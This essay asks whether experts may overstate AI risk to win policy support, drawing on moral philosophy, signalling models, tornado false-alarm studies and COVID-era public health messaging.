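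In *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality*, Cholbi (2020) defines an esoteric theory as one that, if true, gives some people sufficient reason not to believe it and rely on it. For those people, what it would be moral to believe differs from what the evidence supports. Likewise, the researcher thinks the evidence supports 10%, but she wants the legislator to believe 50% because of how he will then vote.

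Sidgwick thought a conscientious person could very rarely be sure that a secret exception to a moral rule would do no harm on the whole. An expert on AI risk has particular reason for doubt, because journalists quote her and younger colleagues copy her.

### The general and the surgeon

In *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend Sidgwick and argue that consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results, have to accept esoteric morality. In one of their cases, a soldier admits to a general that he deserted, and begs not to go to prison for life while his two small children grow up without him. The general trusts the one or two people who know. He moves the soldier to duties behind the lines, has the records destroyed and orders everyone to keep quiet. The army would fight much less well if its soldiers learned that fathers could desert without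 punishment. But they don't learn it, so de Lazari-Radek and Singer think the general may have done right.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer reach a similar conclusion about a surgeon who secretly kills one patient so that the organs can save four others. They argue that the killing would be right if secrecy were certain and the surgeon would never do it again in riskier conditions. But no real surgeon can know these things, so they think it is probably best to tell doctors, in private as well as in public, never to consider it.

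A campaign to exaggerate AI risk would be much harder to hide than the general's act of mercy. Suppose twenty experts agree to say the risk is 50%, and each has a 95% chance of never telling anyone about the agreement. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all twenty keep quiet is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. With fifty experts, it is about 8%. A researcher who exaggerates alone could still be exposed by her old emails or by colleagues who remember what she used to say.

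Singer himself has been accused of telling a noble lie. He once argued that well-off people should give away almost everything they can spare, and later asked the public for roughly 10% of their income. In *Singer and the Noble Lie*, the economist Bryan Caplan suspects that Singer lowered the figure because the full demands of utilitarianism put people off. But Singer had explained this reasoning in his book *One World* (2002), where he wrote that if advocating a very demanding morality has worse results, we ought to advocate a less demanding one.

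Asking people to give 10% is not a lie, but telling them that morality requires no more than 10% would be a lie if the speaker believed it required more. Still, a reader who knows that Singer accepts esoteric morality can't tell from the percentage he recommends publicly how much he thinks people ought to give. Listeners would have the same doubt about an AI expert's risk estimates if they knew she accepted esoteric morality.

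### Government House

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, Bernard Williams called Sidgwick's outlook "Government House utilitarianism", after the residence of colonial governors. The outlook divides people into a class of theorists who understand the utilitarian reasons for moral rules and a class who follow the rules without reflection. Williams thought this division fitted utilitarianism's links with colonialism and showed no concern for openness in society. He also thought Sidgwick was deluded about what the members of such an elite would be like.

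Later utilitarians such as R. M. Hare moved the division inside a single person, who reasons as a utilitarian in calm moments and otherwise relies on simple principles. Williams thought this had equally severe difficulties. Someone is reliably honest because she cares about the truth for its own sake. If she decides in a calm moment that honesty is only a tool, she must somehow forget this under pressure, or she will stop being honest. A researcher who tells the truth about AI because it usually gets good results faces that pressure when a legislator offers his vote in exchange for a higher risk estimate.

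De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept part of the charge. They describe colonial administrators who discuss how to govern people they never consult, and who persuade themselves that whatever suits the empire is best. Open discussion might have exposed their mistakes. De Lazari-Radek and Singer also give consequentialists other reasons to favour openness in most cases. Shared rules help people trust one another, and elites easily find justifications for their own privileges. Most people also don't want those in authority to deceive them, and some utilitarians count that preference even if nobody discovers the deception. But de Lazari-Radek and Singer deny that such deception is always wrong.

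De Lazari-Radek and Singer make this point most forcefully about cases where there is a disaster to prevent. They argue against Brad Hooker, who thinks people should follow the rules that would have the best results if generally accepted, except when breaking one is necessary to prevent disaster. They imagine a country that can defend itself only if its soldiers, who can't judge when a battle is lost, all believe they must stay at their posts until ordered to retreat. One unusually clever soldier correctly sees that resistance is useless and runs. A television crew asks him why. If he tells the truth, other soldiers will start trusting their own judgement and the defence will collapse, so Hooker's exception seems to require him to lie.

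Hooker's reply, *Publicity in morality* (2010), discusses the requirement that moral rules be suitable for everyone to know, teach and use to justify themselves to others. The soldier's lie also depends on an audience that can't handle his reason for running. But the researcher's legislator can understand why a 10% chance of catastrophe might be enough to act on. She wants to lie because he may still reject the argument.

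### Would the policy survive an announcement?

Kant argued in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that an action affecting other people's rights is unjust if announcing the policy behind it would defeat its purpose. He thought that if everyone would oppose a policy on hearing of it, the reason must be that it threatens everyone with injustice.

Kant applied the test even where survival is at stake. He thought a state that had promised to help another would be wrong to break the promise, even if it could save itself no other way, because a state that announced such a policy would find no allies. An expert who announced that she would misstate her estimates whenever human survival was at stake would have the same trouble getting people to believe her.

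Kant admitted that passing the test doesn't make a policy just, because a ruler with overwhelming power has no need to hide his plans. A government that controlled the only superhuman AI could tell its citizens openly that it meant to lie to them. But Kant also thought that failing the test proves a policy unjust, which is harder to accept. It led him to condemn every rebellion, even against a tyrant, because rebels have to conceal their intentions. Sidgwick started from the common view that rebellion is sometimes necessary, but that governments should always resist it and punish its leaders. He concluded that an act can be right even though society does well to condemn it.

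In *Lying* (1978), the philosopher Sissela Bok looked at deception from the perspective of the people deceived. *Test to Determine Whether One Should Lie*, a summary for counsellors, tells them to look first for a truthful alternative and then to ask how the public would react if it knew they had chosen to lie. For deception by governments, Bok looked to consent given in advance. For example, drivers can consent to the use of unmarked police cars, knowing that one may catch them.

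Liars rarely accept being lied to. WWURA's *Lying*, a short review of Bok's book, quotes her remark that they want "the benefits of lying without the risks of being lied to". The researcher would probably be furious if an AI company gave her false safety results because its managers thought she worried too much.

### Two policies put to the public

Suppose a government asks its citizens to approve two policies before any emergency has begun:

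*Experts may overstate AI risk when they judge the public too calm.*

*Officials may keep dangerous technical details secret.*

If citizens approved the first policy, it would stop working, because they would discount every expert's estimate, including the honest ones. They would also have to decide who else could be allowed to lie. Officials who think the public is too frightened could ask to understate the risk on the same grounds. A citizen who doesn't yet know which side is right has no good reason to let only one of them lie, and if she lets both lie, she can't rely on what either tells her.

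The second policy is more like lying about a secret ballot, because it still works when everyone knows about it. An official can say, "We have found a way to use this model to make a virus more infectious, and we won't publish it." This deceives nobody, and citizens don't need the method to decide whether to regulate the model. They can also set conditions, such as letting a committee of legislators inspect what officials withhold.

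Citizens might still refuse the second policy if officials alone decided which details were dangerous, because officials could then hide an embarrassing safety failure as easily as a method for making a weapon. The policy also doesn't allow officials to deny having found anything, because that would deceive the public.

People accept some false alarms, such as office fire drills, even though some workers will believe for a few minutes that the building is burning. A drill is useful because everyone should leave when the alarm sounds, however likely a fire is. But voters need an estimate of AI risk to compare the danger with what they would have to give up to prevent it, and they can't do that with a false number.

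The wording of a policy can also decide whether it passes. A defender of the researcher could narrow the first policy to "an expert may overstate the risk if the danger is real, honest persuasion would fail and nobody will find out". De Lazari-Radek and Singer leave room for this. They say anyone who acts on esoteric morality must be willing for others to do the same in similar circumstances, and they count secrecy as one of those circumstances. Many citizens might accept the narrower policy if they could be sure its conditions would hold. But they cannot limit permission to experts who are right about the danger. They would have to give it to experts who think they are right, which is a much less attractive policy.

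### Consent and survival

Lying to voters also undermines their consent, which a democratic government needs to be legitimate. Samuel Director gives this as one basis for a government's duty of honesty in *Public Health Officials Should Almost Always Tell the Truth*. If voters support an AI law because officials gave them a false estimate of the risk, their consent rests only on a danger that the officials didn't believe in.

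Lying to voters for their own good is paternalism, which many people reject when those deceived are competent adults. A better defense of the lie is that voters who underestimate AI risk also endanger children and foreigners, who have no vote. But the same is true of voters who underestimate the risks of war or pollution. Democracies use elections to settle such disagreements, and an expert who lies to win one gives herself more influence than the other voters agreed to.

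The bluntest reply is that if telling the truth leads to extinction, a lie that prevents it at least preserves people's ability to vote and consent to things later.

Director would allow some lies of this kind. On his view, a government may lie only if it is justifiably confident that the potential harm is very high, that the lie would prevent it and bring a large enough net benefit, and that no permissible alternative would work nearly as well. He doesn't require the public to consent in advance. Some citizens would always refuse, so requiring unanimous consent would rule out every such lie. Majority consent would be easier to get, but a government that had lost the public's trust might not get it, and then it couldn't lie even to save lives in an emergency. People also don't generally think they need a friend's advance consent before telling the friend a beneficial lie.

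Director also agrees that officials need less confidence that a lie will work when the danger is extinction. A lie with a 10% chance of averting extinction might be permissible even if a lie with a 10% chance of averting a mild harm would not be. This concession brings back the main problem with threshold deontology, because someone who fears extinction can nearly always claim a small chance that her lie will help.

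The reply about an extinct public is also weaker than it sounds, because the researcher herself thinks the public will probably survive. It will then have to live with a law it supported because of her lie. An official could use the same reply to justify cancelling an election he expected a reckless candidate to win. Most people would probably rather be deceived than die, but the researcher doesn't know that these are the only alternatives.

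### Honesty for people who judge by results

Some people who are very worried about AI have argued for strict honesty on consequentialist grounds. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008) that people have evolved a tendency to seek power for themselves while sincerely believing that they are acting for the good of the group. By this argument, someone who concludes that she should lie for everyone's benefit is usually wrong, even if she can't find the mistake in her reasoning.

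Even a careful person could be wrong most of the times she decides that a lie is justified. Suppose that lying to the public would be justified on 10 occasions out of 1,000. An expert recognises 9 of the 10, but she also wrongly thinks a lie is justified on a tenth of the other 990, which is 99. So she decides to lie 108 times and is wrong in 11 cases out of 12. If she were wrong on only one in a thousand of the other occasions, about nine in ten of her decisions to lie would be correct. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore strong against people who often see justified lies where there are none, but weak against someone with very good judgement. The bias he describes would make it hard for people to tell whether their judgement is that good.

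The defender could also say that it is worth being wrong eleven times to prevent extinction once. This might be true if the mistaken lies did little harm, but one of them could speed up an arms race or lead people to ignore a true warning. A different weakness is that self-interest sometimes favours honesty. A researcher who wants to protect her reputation has a selfish reason to believe that she should never lie, so that belief could be biased as well.

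Paul Christiano's *Integrity for consequentialists* (2016) argues that a consequentialist should consider the effects of being the kind of person who would tell a particular lie, as well as the effects of telling it. This is because other people decide whether to trust someone by judging her character, including how she would behave when they couldn't check. If the researcher would say whatever gets the bill passed, the legislator may suspect this from her record or from what her colleagues say about her. He would then have little reason to believe even her honest estimate of 10%.

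If Christiano is right, a willingness to lie can do harm even if nobody ever exposes a lie. This is a problem for Sidgwick, whose argument depends on keeping particular acts secret. But people often judge character badly, as the success of confidence tricksters shows. Christiano's argument is also weaker when an expert with an excellent reputation believes that one decisive vote is left and that nobody's trust will matter afterwards. The legislator could protect himself by asking the expert in advance whether she would lie to him to prevent extinction. If she would, she has to lie about that too, unless she adopts something like Yudkowsky's later idea of "meta-honesty", which means being honest about when one would lie.

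Sidgwick's doctrine also makes public arguments for honesty harder to trust. A utilitarian who secretly approved of noble lies would still want the public to think that experts never tell them, and so might publish the same essays as Yudkowsky and Christiano. This is not evidence that either of them is insincere. But a listener can learn more about an expert's honesty from what she says when honesty is against her interests, for example when she gives a lower estimate of the danger than her allies want to hear.

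## When does exaggerating a danger work, and when does it fail?

An exaggerated warning works only if people believe it, and people who suspect exaggeration discount what they hear. In economists' models of this problem, one person knows something, another has to act on it, and the two want different things. The models leave out most of politics, but they can be used to calculate how much a speaker can exaggerate before an audience that expects exaggeration stops listening.

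### A public that acts at 50%

Suppose the public thinks a new danger is 30% likely to be severe, and will accept costly precautions if it thinks the chance is at least 50%. A warner finds out whether the danger is severe, then either warns the public or says nothing. The public wants precautions only if the danger is severe, but the warner wants them even if it isn't.

If she warns only when the danger is severe, the public believes her and acts in 30% of cases. She can double that without hiding anything. Suppose she announces that she will warn whenever the danger is severe and also 3 times in 7 when it isn't, and that something forces her to keep to this rule. Out of 100 dangers, 30 are severe, and she warns about all of them. She also warns about 30 of the other 70. After a warning, the chance that the danger is severe is

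30 ÷ (30 + 30) = 50%.

This is just enough to persuade the public, so it acts in 60 cases out of 100. If she warned any more often, the public would think the danger less than 50% likely even after a warning, and nobody would act.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives a numerical example of a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict. The judge knows that 70% of defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed his investigation to get convictions. She reasons correctly and still convicts 60% of defendants.

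The warner's extra influence leads the public to make worse decisions. Under her rule, the public makes the right choice in 70 cases out of 100, because it acts against the 30 severe dangers and leaves 40 of the other 70 alone. It would also have been right 70 times if it had ignored her and never acted. If she had warned only about severe dangers, it would have been right every time.

The 60% figure doesn't support the case for noble lies, because the prosecutor never lies. He chooses whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, but must by law report everything he finds. An AI safety institute could do something similar by choosing a test so sensitive that it flagged every severely dangerous system along with 3 in 7 of the others, then publishing its method and all its results. That policy would pass Kant's publicity test, since the calculation already assumes that the public knows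 about it. The researcher who tells a legislator "fifty per cent" has announced no rule, and nothing would make her keep to one.

### When nothing holds the warner to a rule

Suppose instead that the warner only promises to follow the rule. Whenever she finds that a danger is mild, she ought to stay quiet, but she will be tempted to warn anyway because she can get precautions that way and nobody will know. A public that understands this will expect a warning whatever she has found, so it will learn nothing from her, keep its estimate at 30% and do nothing.

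Economists call this kind of communication cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes it as talk that the listener can't verify and in which the speaker can lie without direct penalty. By contrast, a speaker who has to show her evidence can withhold some of it but can't invent it. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe two extreme cases of cheap talk. If the speaker and the listener want exactly the same thing, she can tell him everything she knows and he can believe her, but if they want opposite things, he learns nothing from what she says.

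An expert and a legislator usually want some of the same things. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that a speaker in this position ends up reporting only the range in which her information lies. Suppose the expert's estimate of a risk is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100%. The legislator wants to set the strictness of a law, on a scale from 0 to 100, equal to the risk, but she wants it ten points stricter. If he believed her estimates, she would add ten points to each. He would then learn to subtract ten, and she would have a reason to add more.

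This stops only when she gives up on exact numbers. In this example, she can credibly tell him only whether the risk is below or above 30%. If she says "below", he sets the law's strictness at 15, the middle of that range, and if "above", at 65. At an estimate of exactly 30%, she would like a strictness of 40, halfway between the two, so she has no reason to misreport her estimate. But he now sets the same law whether she believes the risk is 35% or 95%.

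She is worse off too. On average, the law ends up 16.5 points away from the strictness she wants, whereas it would be ten points away if the legislator knew what she knows. If she wanted the law at least 25 points stricter than he did, he could learn nothing from her.

### Honest warners among exaggerators

In Sobel and Crawford's model, the listener knows how far the speaker's aims differ from his own, but a real legislator doesn't know which experts are exaggerating. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* models this kind of doubt. A firm reads a central bank's report before deciding how much to invest, and can't tell whether the report is the official one or a message the country's leader chose.

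The same doubt can be added to the example of the warner. Suppose that honest warners always warn about a severe danger but also make mistakes, and raise the alarm about 20% of the dangers that aren't severe. Exaggerators warn every time. The public thinks 80% of warners are honest, but it can't tell which ones. When there is no severe danger, the chance of hearing a warning from any one of them is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1, or 36%. A warning therefore raises the public's belief to

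0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.36) = 54%,

and the public acts. The exaggerators succeed because most warners are honest, so a warning still means something. The table shows what happens as exaggerators become more common.

| Exaggerators per 100 warners | Public's belief after a warning | Does it act? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | Yes |
| 10 | 60% | Yes |
| 20 | 54% | Yes |
| 30 | 49% | No |
| 50 | 42% | No |
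| 100 | 30% | No |

The public stops acting when the number of exaggerators rises from 28 to 29. The 71 honest warners then lose their audience too. Each exaggerator can tell herself that one more will make no difference, because she has little reason to think she will be the twenty-ninth.

The results in the table depend on how many experts the public believes are exaggerating, which may differ from the true number. A company that wanted to avoid regulation could persuade people that 30 in every 100 AI risk experts were exaggerating. The public would then ignore all of the experts, even if none had ever exaggerated. A single proven case of exaggeration would make the company's accusation much easier to believe.

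A false alarm does further damage to the person who gave it. Suppose the public heeds one expert's warning and the danger turns out to be mild. Out of 100 warners, 16 would have made that mistake honestly (20% of the 80 honest ones), and all 20 exaggerators would have given the same warning. The chance that this expert is honest falls from 80% to

16 ÷ (16 + 20) = 44%.

Her next warning raises the public's belief to only about 40%, and the public ignores it. If she is honest, she has lost her audience because of one ordinary mistake, and the danger she is now warning about may be severe. In a world without exaggerators, the public would have put her mistake down to bad luck and listened to her again.

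Giving a correct warning wouldn't restore the reputation of a person suspected of exaggerating, because exaggerators also warn when the danger really is severe. She can clear herself only by staying quiet when an exaggerator would have raised the alarm.

### If there is only one decision

According to the argument from urgency, a lie has no downside if people discover it too late. In the example, this is true when there is only one decision. The public heeds an exaggerator's first warning, and if she never gives another, her loss of reputation doesn't matter to her.

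Exaggeration stops working when listeners know that an expert thinks this is the last decision that counts and so has no reputation left to protect. If they conclude that half of all experts would exaggerate in that position, a warning raises their estimate of the probability of danger only to 42%, and they don't act. Experts who announce that this is the decisive year therefore give people a reason to discount what they say next, even if they are honest.

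Exaggerators do badly when the public has more than one decision to make. Suppose the public faces a series of separate dangers, each 30% likely to be severe, and learns after each one whether it was. An exaggerator keeps her audience only while every danger turns out to be severe, so the chance that the public still heeds her at the third decision is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. For an honest warner the chance is about 90%. This is the sum of an 81% chance that she has stayed quiet about at least one of the first two dangers, and so shown that she isn't an exaggerator, and a 9% chance that both were severe.

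A cleverer exaggerator would stay quiet about several mild dangers so that people would believe her about the one that mattered most to her. Her silence would be weaker evidence than it is in the example. She would also have to be honest for most of her career and recognise the right moment to exaggerate.

AI policy looks much more like a series of decisions than a single one. Legislators who want to limit dangerous AI development have to pass a law, fund an agency to enforce it, revise its limits as the technology changes and resist pressure to repeal it. If the limits depend on a treaty, other governments have to believe the experts too. Even most people who are very alarmed about AI think any catastrophe is a few years away, which leaves time for many of these decisions and for someone to find an old email showing that the experts exaggerated.

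Someone defending the lie could answer that laws are hard to repeal. If the researcher's "fifty per cent" gets the bill passed, the law may stay in force after people stop believing the number, because repealing it would also take a majority. This might work for a law that needs little attention after it passes, but it works badly when a regulator must keep citing expert estimates to persuade the public to accept new restrictions.

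### What false tornado warnings do

The example assumes that people keep track of false alarms. About three in four tornado warnings in the United States are false, so researchers have many opportunities to test this assumption.

The strongest evidence that false alarms lead to more deaths comes from *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009). They used a regression to compare casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different shares of false warnings, holding other factors constant. Where the share was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people on average and injured 14% to 32% more. The estimates vary with how the areas are drawn and over which years false alarms are counted.

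Simmons and Sutter also asked whether forecasters could save lives by warning more readily. Extra warnings reduce casualties by catching more tornadoes but increase them by adding false alarms. The two effects were about equal in size, so forecasters had nothing to gain by warning more or less readily.

Simmons and Sutter counted deaths and injuries, but didn't observe whether anyone had ignored a warning. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues tried to measure behaviour directly by interviewing people within a month of a tornado warning about what they had done. They noted that most earlier research on disasters had found no "cry wolf" effect, but they found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken shelter. The association was weak, and they urged caution in interpreting it.

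In their interviews, nearly two-thirds of people rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although in most areas more than half of the warnings were false. Whether people took shelter was significantly related to the true false alarm rate, but not to their impression of it. So if false alarms were changing people's behaviour, it wasn't because they had consciously worked out that the warnings were unreliable.

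Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no evidence that false alarms led people to ignore tornado warnings. They surveyed more than 4,000 adults in the southeastern states, who guessed on average that 39% of tornado warnings in their area were false. The actual rate in their counties averaged about 87%. Neither the actual rate nor the number of warnings in a county predicted whether people said they had protected themselves. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had. Asked how a false alarm would affect them, 58% said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, though 38% said they would second-guess future warnings. Respondents mainly reported feeling relieved and grateful after a false alarm.

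These results don't refute Simmons and Sutter. People may remember their own behaviour as better than it was, and what they say they would do after a false alarm is weaker evidence than a death count. About 30% of the people Lim and colleagues surveyed lived in counties where every tornado warning had been false, which left less variation in which to detect an effect. Together, the tornado studies suggest that false alarms may reduce people's response to warnings, but by much less than the sudden loss of audience in the worked example.

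This means that people often forgive false alarms or fail to notice them, which could give an exaggerator some comfort. But the alarms in these studies were honest mistakes by forecasters with limited equipment. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what "false alarm" meant, many thought of a reasonable warning about a storm that then changed, but others thought of warnings with no justification. Trainor and colleagues worried that this second view could breed mistrust of forecasters. Nobody in these studies had learned that a forecaster invented a tornado to make people more careful. In the worked example, an expert caught doing something like that would have a 0% chance of being honest, and her next warning would leave the public's estimate at 30%, where it started.

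*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports a laboratory experiment in which people decided each night whether to salt a town's roads against ice, with advice from a computer program that sometimes gave false alarms. Slightly lowering the rate of false alarms made no significant difference to whether people followed the advice, but adding the probability of freezing to the forecast made them follow the advice more often and decide better. This favours the researcher's frank answer of "about ten per cent", although her figure is a personal judgement and, unlike a frost forecast, can't be checked against past winters.

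### Dangers nobody has lived through

People who hear tornado warnings are familiar with tornadoes, and Lim told the magazine Nautilus that their response may be a poor guide to how they would respond to an unprecedented dam breach. The magazine was reporting on Carnation, a small town below a dam in Washington state, where the warning siren went off by mistake eight times in four years. The first time, in 2020, a recorded voice announced that the dam had failed, and residents fled. Later, the mayor drove up to the evacuation site at each alarm and found that nobody was coming. One resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, though she said this was probably the wrong decision. The head of a local centre for older people said the false alarms had made the centre better prepared.

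People in Hawaii were similarly divided after a false alert of an incoming missile in 2018. At least one person told researchers that he could never trust the state's emergency agency again, while others said they would take more precautions next time. Major and Atwood (1997), in *Changes in media credibility when a predicted disaster doesn't happen*, also found that some people trusted news reports about an earthquake prediction more after the quake didn't happen, some trusted them less, and some didn't change their minds.

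An AI catastrophe differs even from these dangers, because an alarm about it may never turn out to be clearly false. The people of Carnation knew within an hour that the dam had held. Suppose one expert gives a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2035 and another gives 50%, and the public thinks each equally likely to have the right number. If 2035 passes safely, the chance that the first expert was right rises only from 50% to

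0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.5) = 64%.

If an honest expert and an exaggerator both warn of an AI catastrophe without giving a date, the public learns almost nothing about who was right from a year without one. Events are therefore less likely to discredit the exaggerator than if she were forecasting tornadoes, and her main risk is that someone discovers what she really believed. But the honest expert can't prove herself right either, so once people suspect her of exaggerating, it is hard for her to convince them otherwise.

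The public also has less basis for its starting belief about AI risk. People in tornado country know roughly how often tornadoes come and can weigh a warning against that. There is no record of past AI catastrophes, so people's idea of the risk comes largely from the same experts whose warnings they are trying to judge. In the worked example, the public can fall back on a reliable estimate of 30% when it stops trusting the warners. With AI, it might not know what to fall back on and might decide that the whole subject was invented.

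People who understate the danger can lose trust in the same way. In an online experiment that Nautilus describes, people received seasonal forecasts and could pay for protection against extreme weather. Those who often got false alarms spent less on protection. Those whose forecasts often missed extreme seasons spent more, even when a safe season was forecast, because they had stopped believing the forecasts. If an official falsely calls AI safe, one serious accident could leave nobody believing him about the systems that really are safe.

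Tornado warnings also require little of people. They may sensibly spend twenty minutes in a basement for a one in four chance of a tornado, whereas restrictions on AI could cost a great deal and last for years. In the worked example, the public acts only when it thinks the chance of harm is at least 50%, which makes sense if precautions cost half as much as the harm they would prevent. If they cost a tenth as much, the public should act at 10%. If an advocate honestly persuades the public to lower its threshold to 30%, it will take precautions without any warning.

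## What does the record of health and climate messaging show?

During the COVID-19 pandemic, American health officials needed millions of people to act quickly, and the truth didn't always seem likely to persuade them. Critics accused Anthony Fauci, then director of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, of telling noble lies about masks and herd immunity. The evidence mostly suggests that he made an honest mistake about masks and stated it too confidently. But he told a newspaper that opinion polls had influenced the figures he gave for herd immunity.

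### Mask advice, February to April 2020

On 29 February 2020, the US surgeon general, Jerome Adams, told Americans on Twitter to "STOP BUYING MASKS!" In the tweet, reproduced by 10News, he called masks "NOT effective in preventing general public from catching #Coronavirus" and warned that a shortage among health workers would endanger everyone. At the time, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended masks only for people with symptoms and their caregivers.

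Fauci gave similar advice on *60 Minutes* on 8 March. "There's no reason to be walking around with a mask," he said, as CBS News (2020) reported. He thought that a mask might block some droplets but would protect wearers less than they imagined, and that they would keep touching their faces to adjust it. When the interviewer suggested that widespread use could cause a shortage, Fauci answered, "Exactly. That's the point," according to the transcript published by Lead Stories (2020).

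On 3 April the CDC reversed its advice and recommended cloth face coverings in public places where people couldn't keep their distance. It cited new evidence that people without symptoms could spread the virus by speaking, coughing or sneezing, according to Snopes' *Did Anthony Fauci Say People No Longer Need to Wear Masks?*

Reason's *While a Real Epidemic Raged, the Surgeon General Was Spreading Misinformation* called the early claims "noble lies" meant to save masks for health workers. Fauci's later remarks gave this charge some support. The Hill's *Fauci* reports that in June 2020 he told a financial news site that masks work, and explained that officials had been worried because masks "were in very short supply". In an interview the following year, Nieman Reports' *Dr. Anthony Fauci*, he recalled hearing in the White House Situation Room that officials shouldn't get people to buy masks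 because too few would be left for those treating patients.

A mask could protect a nurse bending over a coughing patient and still do little for a shopper, so hospitals could desperately need masks even if wearing them in public didn't work. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Fauci reasoned that if only people with coughs and fevers spread the virus, most of them would be isolating at home, and masks in the street would achieve very little.

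The best evidence that Fauci believed his own advice is an email he sent on 5 February to Sylvia Burwell, a former health secretary who had asked him about masks before a trip. *A social media post using old Fauci email falsely claims that Fauci lied* (Kertscher, 2021) quotes him telling her that a typical drugstore mask "is not really effective in keeping out virus". He thought it might help slightly against larger droplets, but he advised her not to wear one. One traveller's mask would have made no difference to hospital supplies, so he had no reason to mislead her. When the email became public in 2021, people shared it as proof that "everyone was lied to", but it matches what he later told the public.

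Fauci also agreed on national television that widespread use could leave too few masks for the people who needed them most. Someone telling a noble lie to protect the supply would have had reason to hide that concern.

But the email can't show what he believed a month later. Townhall, a conservative website, quotes him saying in July 2022 that information about spread by people without symptoms began to arrive in late January or early February 2020, although officials "did not fully appreciate the extent of that". If the evidence built up gradually, worry about supplies could have made officials slower to act on it without any of them saying something they believed was false.

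Even if the officials were sincere, they claimed to know more than they did. Fauci told Nieman Reports that officials had no data showing that masks prevented infection outside hospitals. In his tweet, Adams turned this lack of data into a flat claim that masks were "NOT effective". Kant considered it a kind of lie to present as certain what one knows to be uncertain, though Adams may not have noticed that he was doing this.

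He could have made the same request honestly by saying that nobody knew whether masks protected healthy people in the street, that hospitals were running short, and that people should leave the masks for hospitals. The CDC would then have had much less to take back in April. Officials could also have suggested homemade masks, which don't reduce hospitals' supply, while saying that their benefit was uncertain. Fauci later listed the discovery that cloth masks work among his reasons for changing his advice.

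By the start of July 2020, Fauci thought the early advice was well meant but "detrimental in getting the message across", as he said in an interview published as WNYC's *Fauci*. President Trump used the reversal to discredit him, saying "Dr. Fauci said 'don't wear masks,' and now he says 'wear them,'" as quoted in CBS News' *Fauci says he doesn't like "to be pitted against the president"*. This kind of attack is equally effective whether a scientist lied or learned something new. Fauci told *InStyle* magazine that he didn't regret his advice, because it had been correct in the context of the time. By October 2022 he was more critical of himself, and said he would have "analyzed it a little bit better", according to PolitiFact.

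### The rising herd-immunity figure

A population reaches herd immunity when so many people are immune that each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. In the simplest model, the share who must be immune is

1 − 1/R₀,

where R₀ is the number of people each carrier infects when nobody is immune. Early data from China and Italy put R₀ at about 3, which gives 67%, so many experts said that 60–70% of people would have to be immune.

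*How much herd immunity is enough* (2020), a New York Times article published on 24 December, traced the rise in Fauci's herd immunity figure. Governing's *But I would say 75 to 85% would have to get vaccinated* (2020) recorded the 75–85% range he gave on 15 December. The last column of the table shows the R₀ implied by his figures.

| When | Share he said must be immune | R₀ implied |
|---|---|---|
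| Early in the pandemic | 60–70% | 2.5–3.3 |
| About November 2020 | 70–75% | 3.3–4 |
| Mid-December 2020 | 75–85% | 4–6.7 |
| The "real range" he gave the New York Times | 70–90% | 3.3–10 |

Fauci told the newspaper he had raised the number deliberately, partly because of new science and partly because he felt the country was ready to hear what he really thought. When polls found that only about half of Americans would take a vaccine, he said 70–75%. When newer surveys put the share at 60% or more, he thought, "I can nudge this up a bit," and went to 80 or 85%. He still wouldn't say 90% in public because he wasn't sure enough people would choose to get vaccinated, and the figure might discourage them.

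The economist David Friedman, in *Fauci, Lying, Greyhound Racing, and Trump*, objects that polls about vaccines are not evidence of how many people must be immune. A blog published by the scientific publisher PLOS defends Fauci on the grounds that more infectious variants had appeared, which raise R₀ and therefore the herd immunity threshold. In the writer's view, Fauci was neither correcting an error nor being evasive.

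New evidence can explain why Fauci thought the figure might be as high as 85%, and epidemiologists whom the New York Times consulted agreed that the old range was almost certainly too low. It explains the timing less well. His estimate rose from 70–75% to 80–85% in about a month, which would require R₀ to rise by between a half and two-thirds. A more infectious variant had just appeared in Britain, but some of the other evidence was months old by then, including the discovery that Chinese scientists had undercounted early cases. The polls, which Fauci himself cited, were recent.

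Fauci may not have said anything he believed false, since the earlier threshold of 70–75% lay within the range he thought possible. But if he gave only the bottom of the range because he thought people weren't ready for the rest, he misled them into thinking they had less far to go. The evidence that he did so is unusually good, because he described his own motive. The case also shows that a noble deception can understate a problem to stop people from giving up.

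Other experts did not give a precise figure for the herd immunity threshold. The CDC said that experts didn't know it, and Katherine O'Brien, the World Health Organization's director of immunisation, thought officials should say the same. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, pointed out that vaccinating nearly everyone at high risk would make COVID-19 a milder disease even if the virus kept spreading. People who heard these messages still had a reason to get vaccinated, whatever the threshold turned out to be.

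Fauci later moved towards the same approach. In a remark quoted in The Daily Beast's *Dr. Fauci Shouldn’t Have Publicly Dismissed Herd Immunity*, he said that people were getting confused by a "mystical level" of immunity and that infections would fall if enough people were vaccinated.

### What candour costs

We can't observe how people would have responded to franker officials in 2020, but researchers can give different messages to randomly chosen groups and compare the responses. The largest such study supports part of the case for shading the truth. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) reported experiments on representative samples of more than 13,000 people. Half were Danes and half Americans, according to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*. The researchers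 registered their plans before collecting the data, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards.

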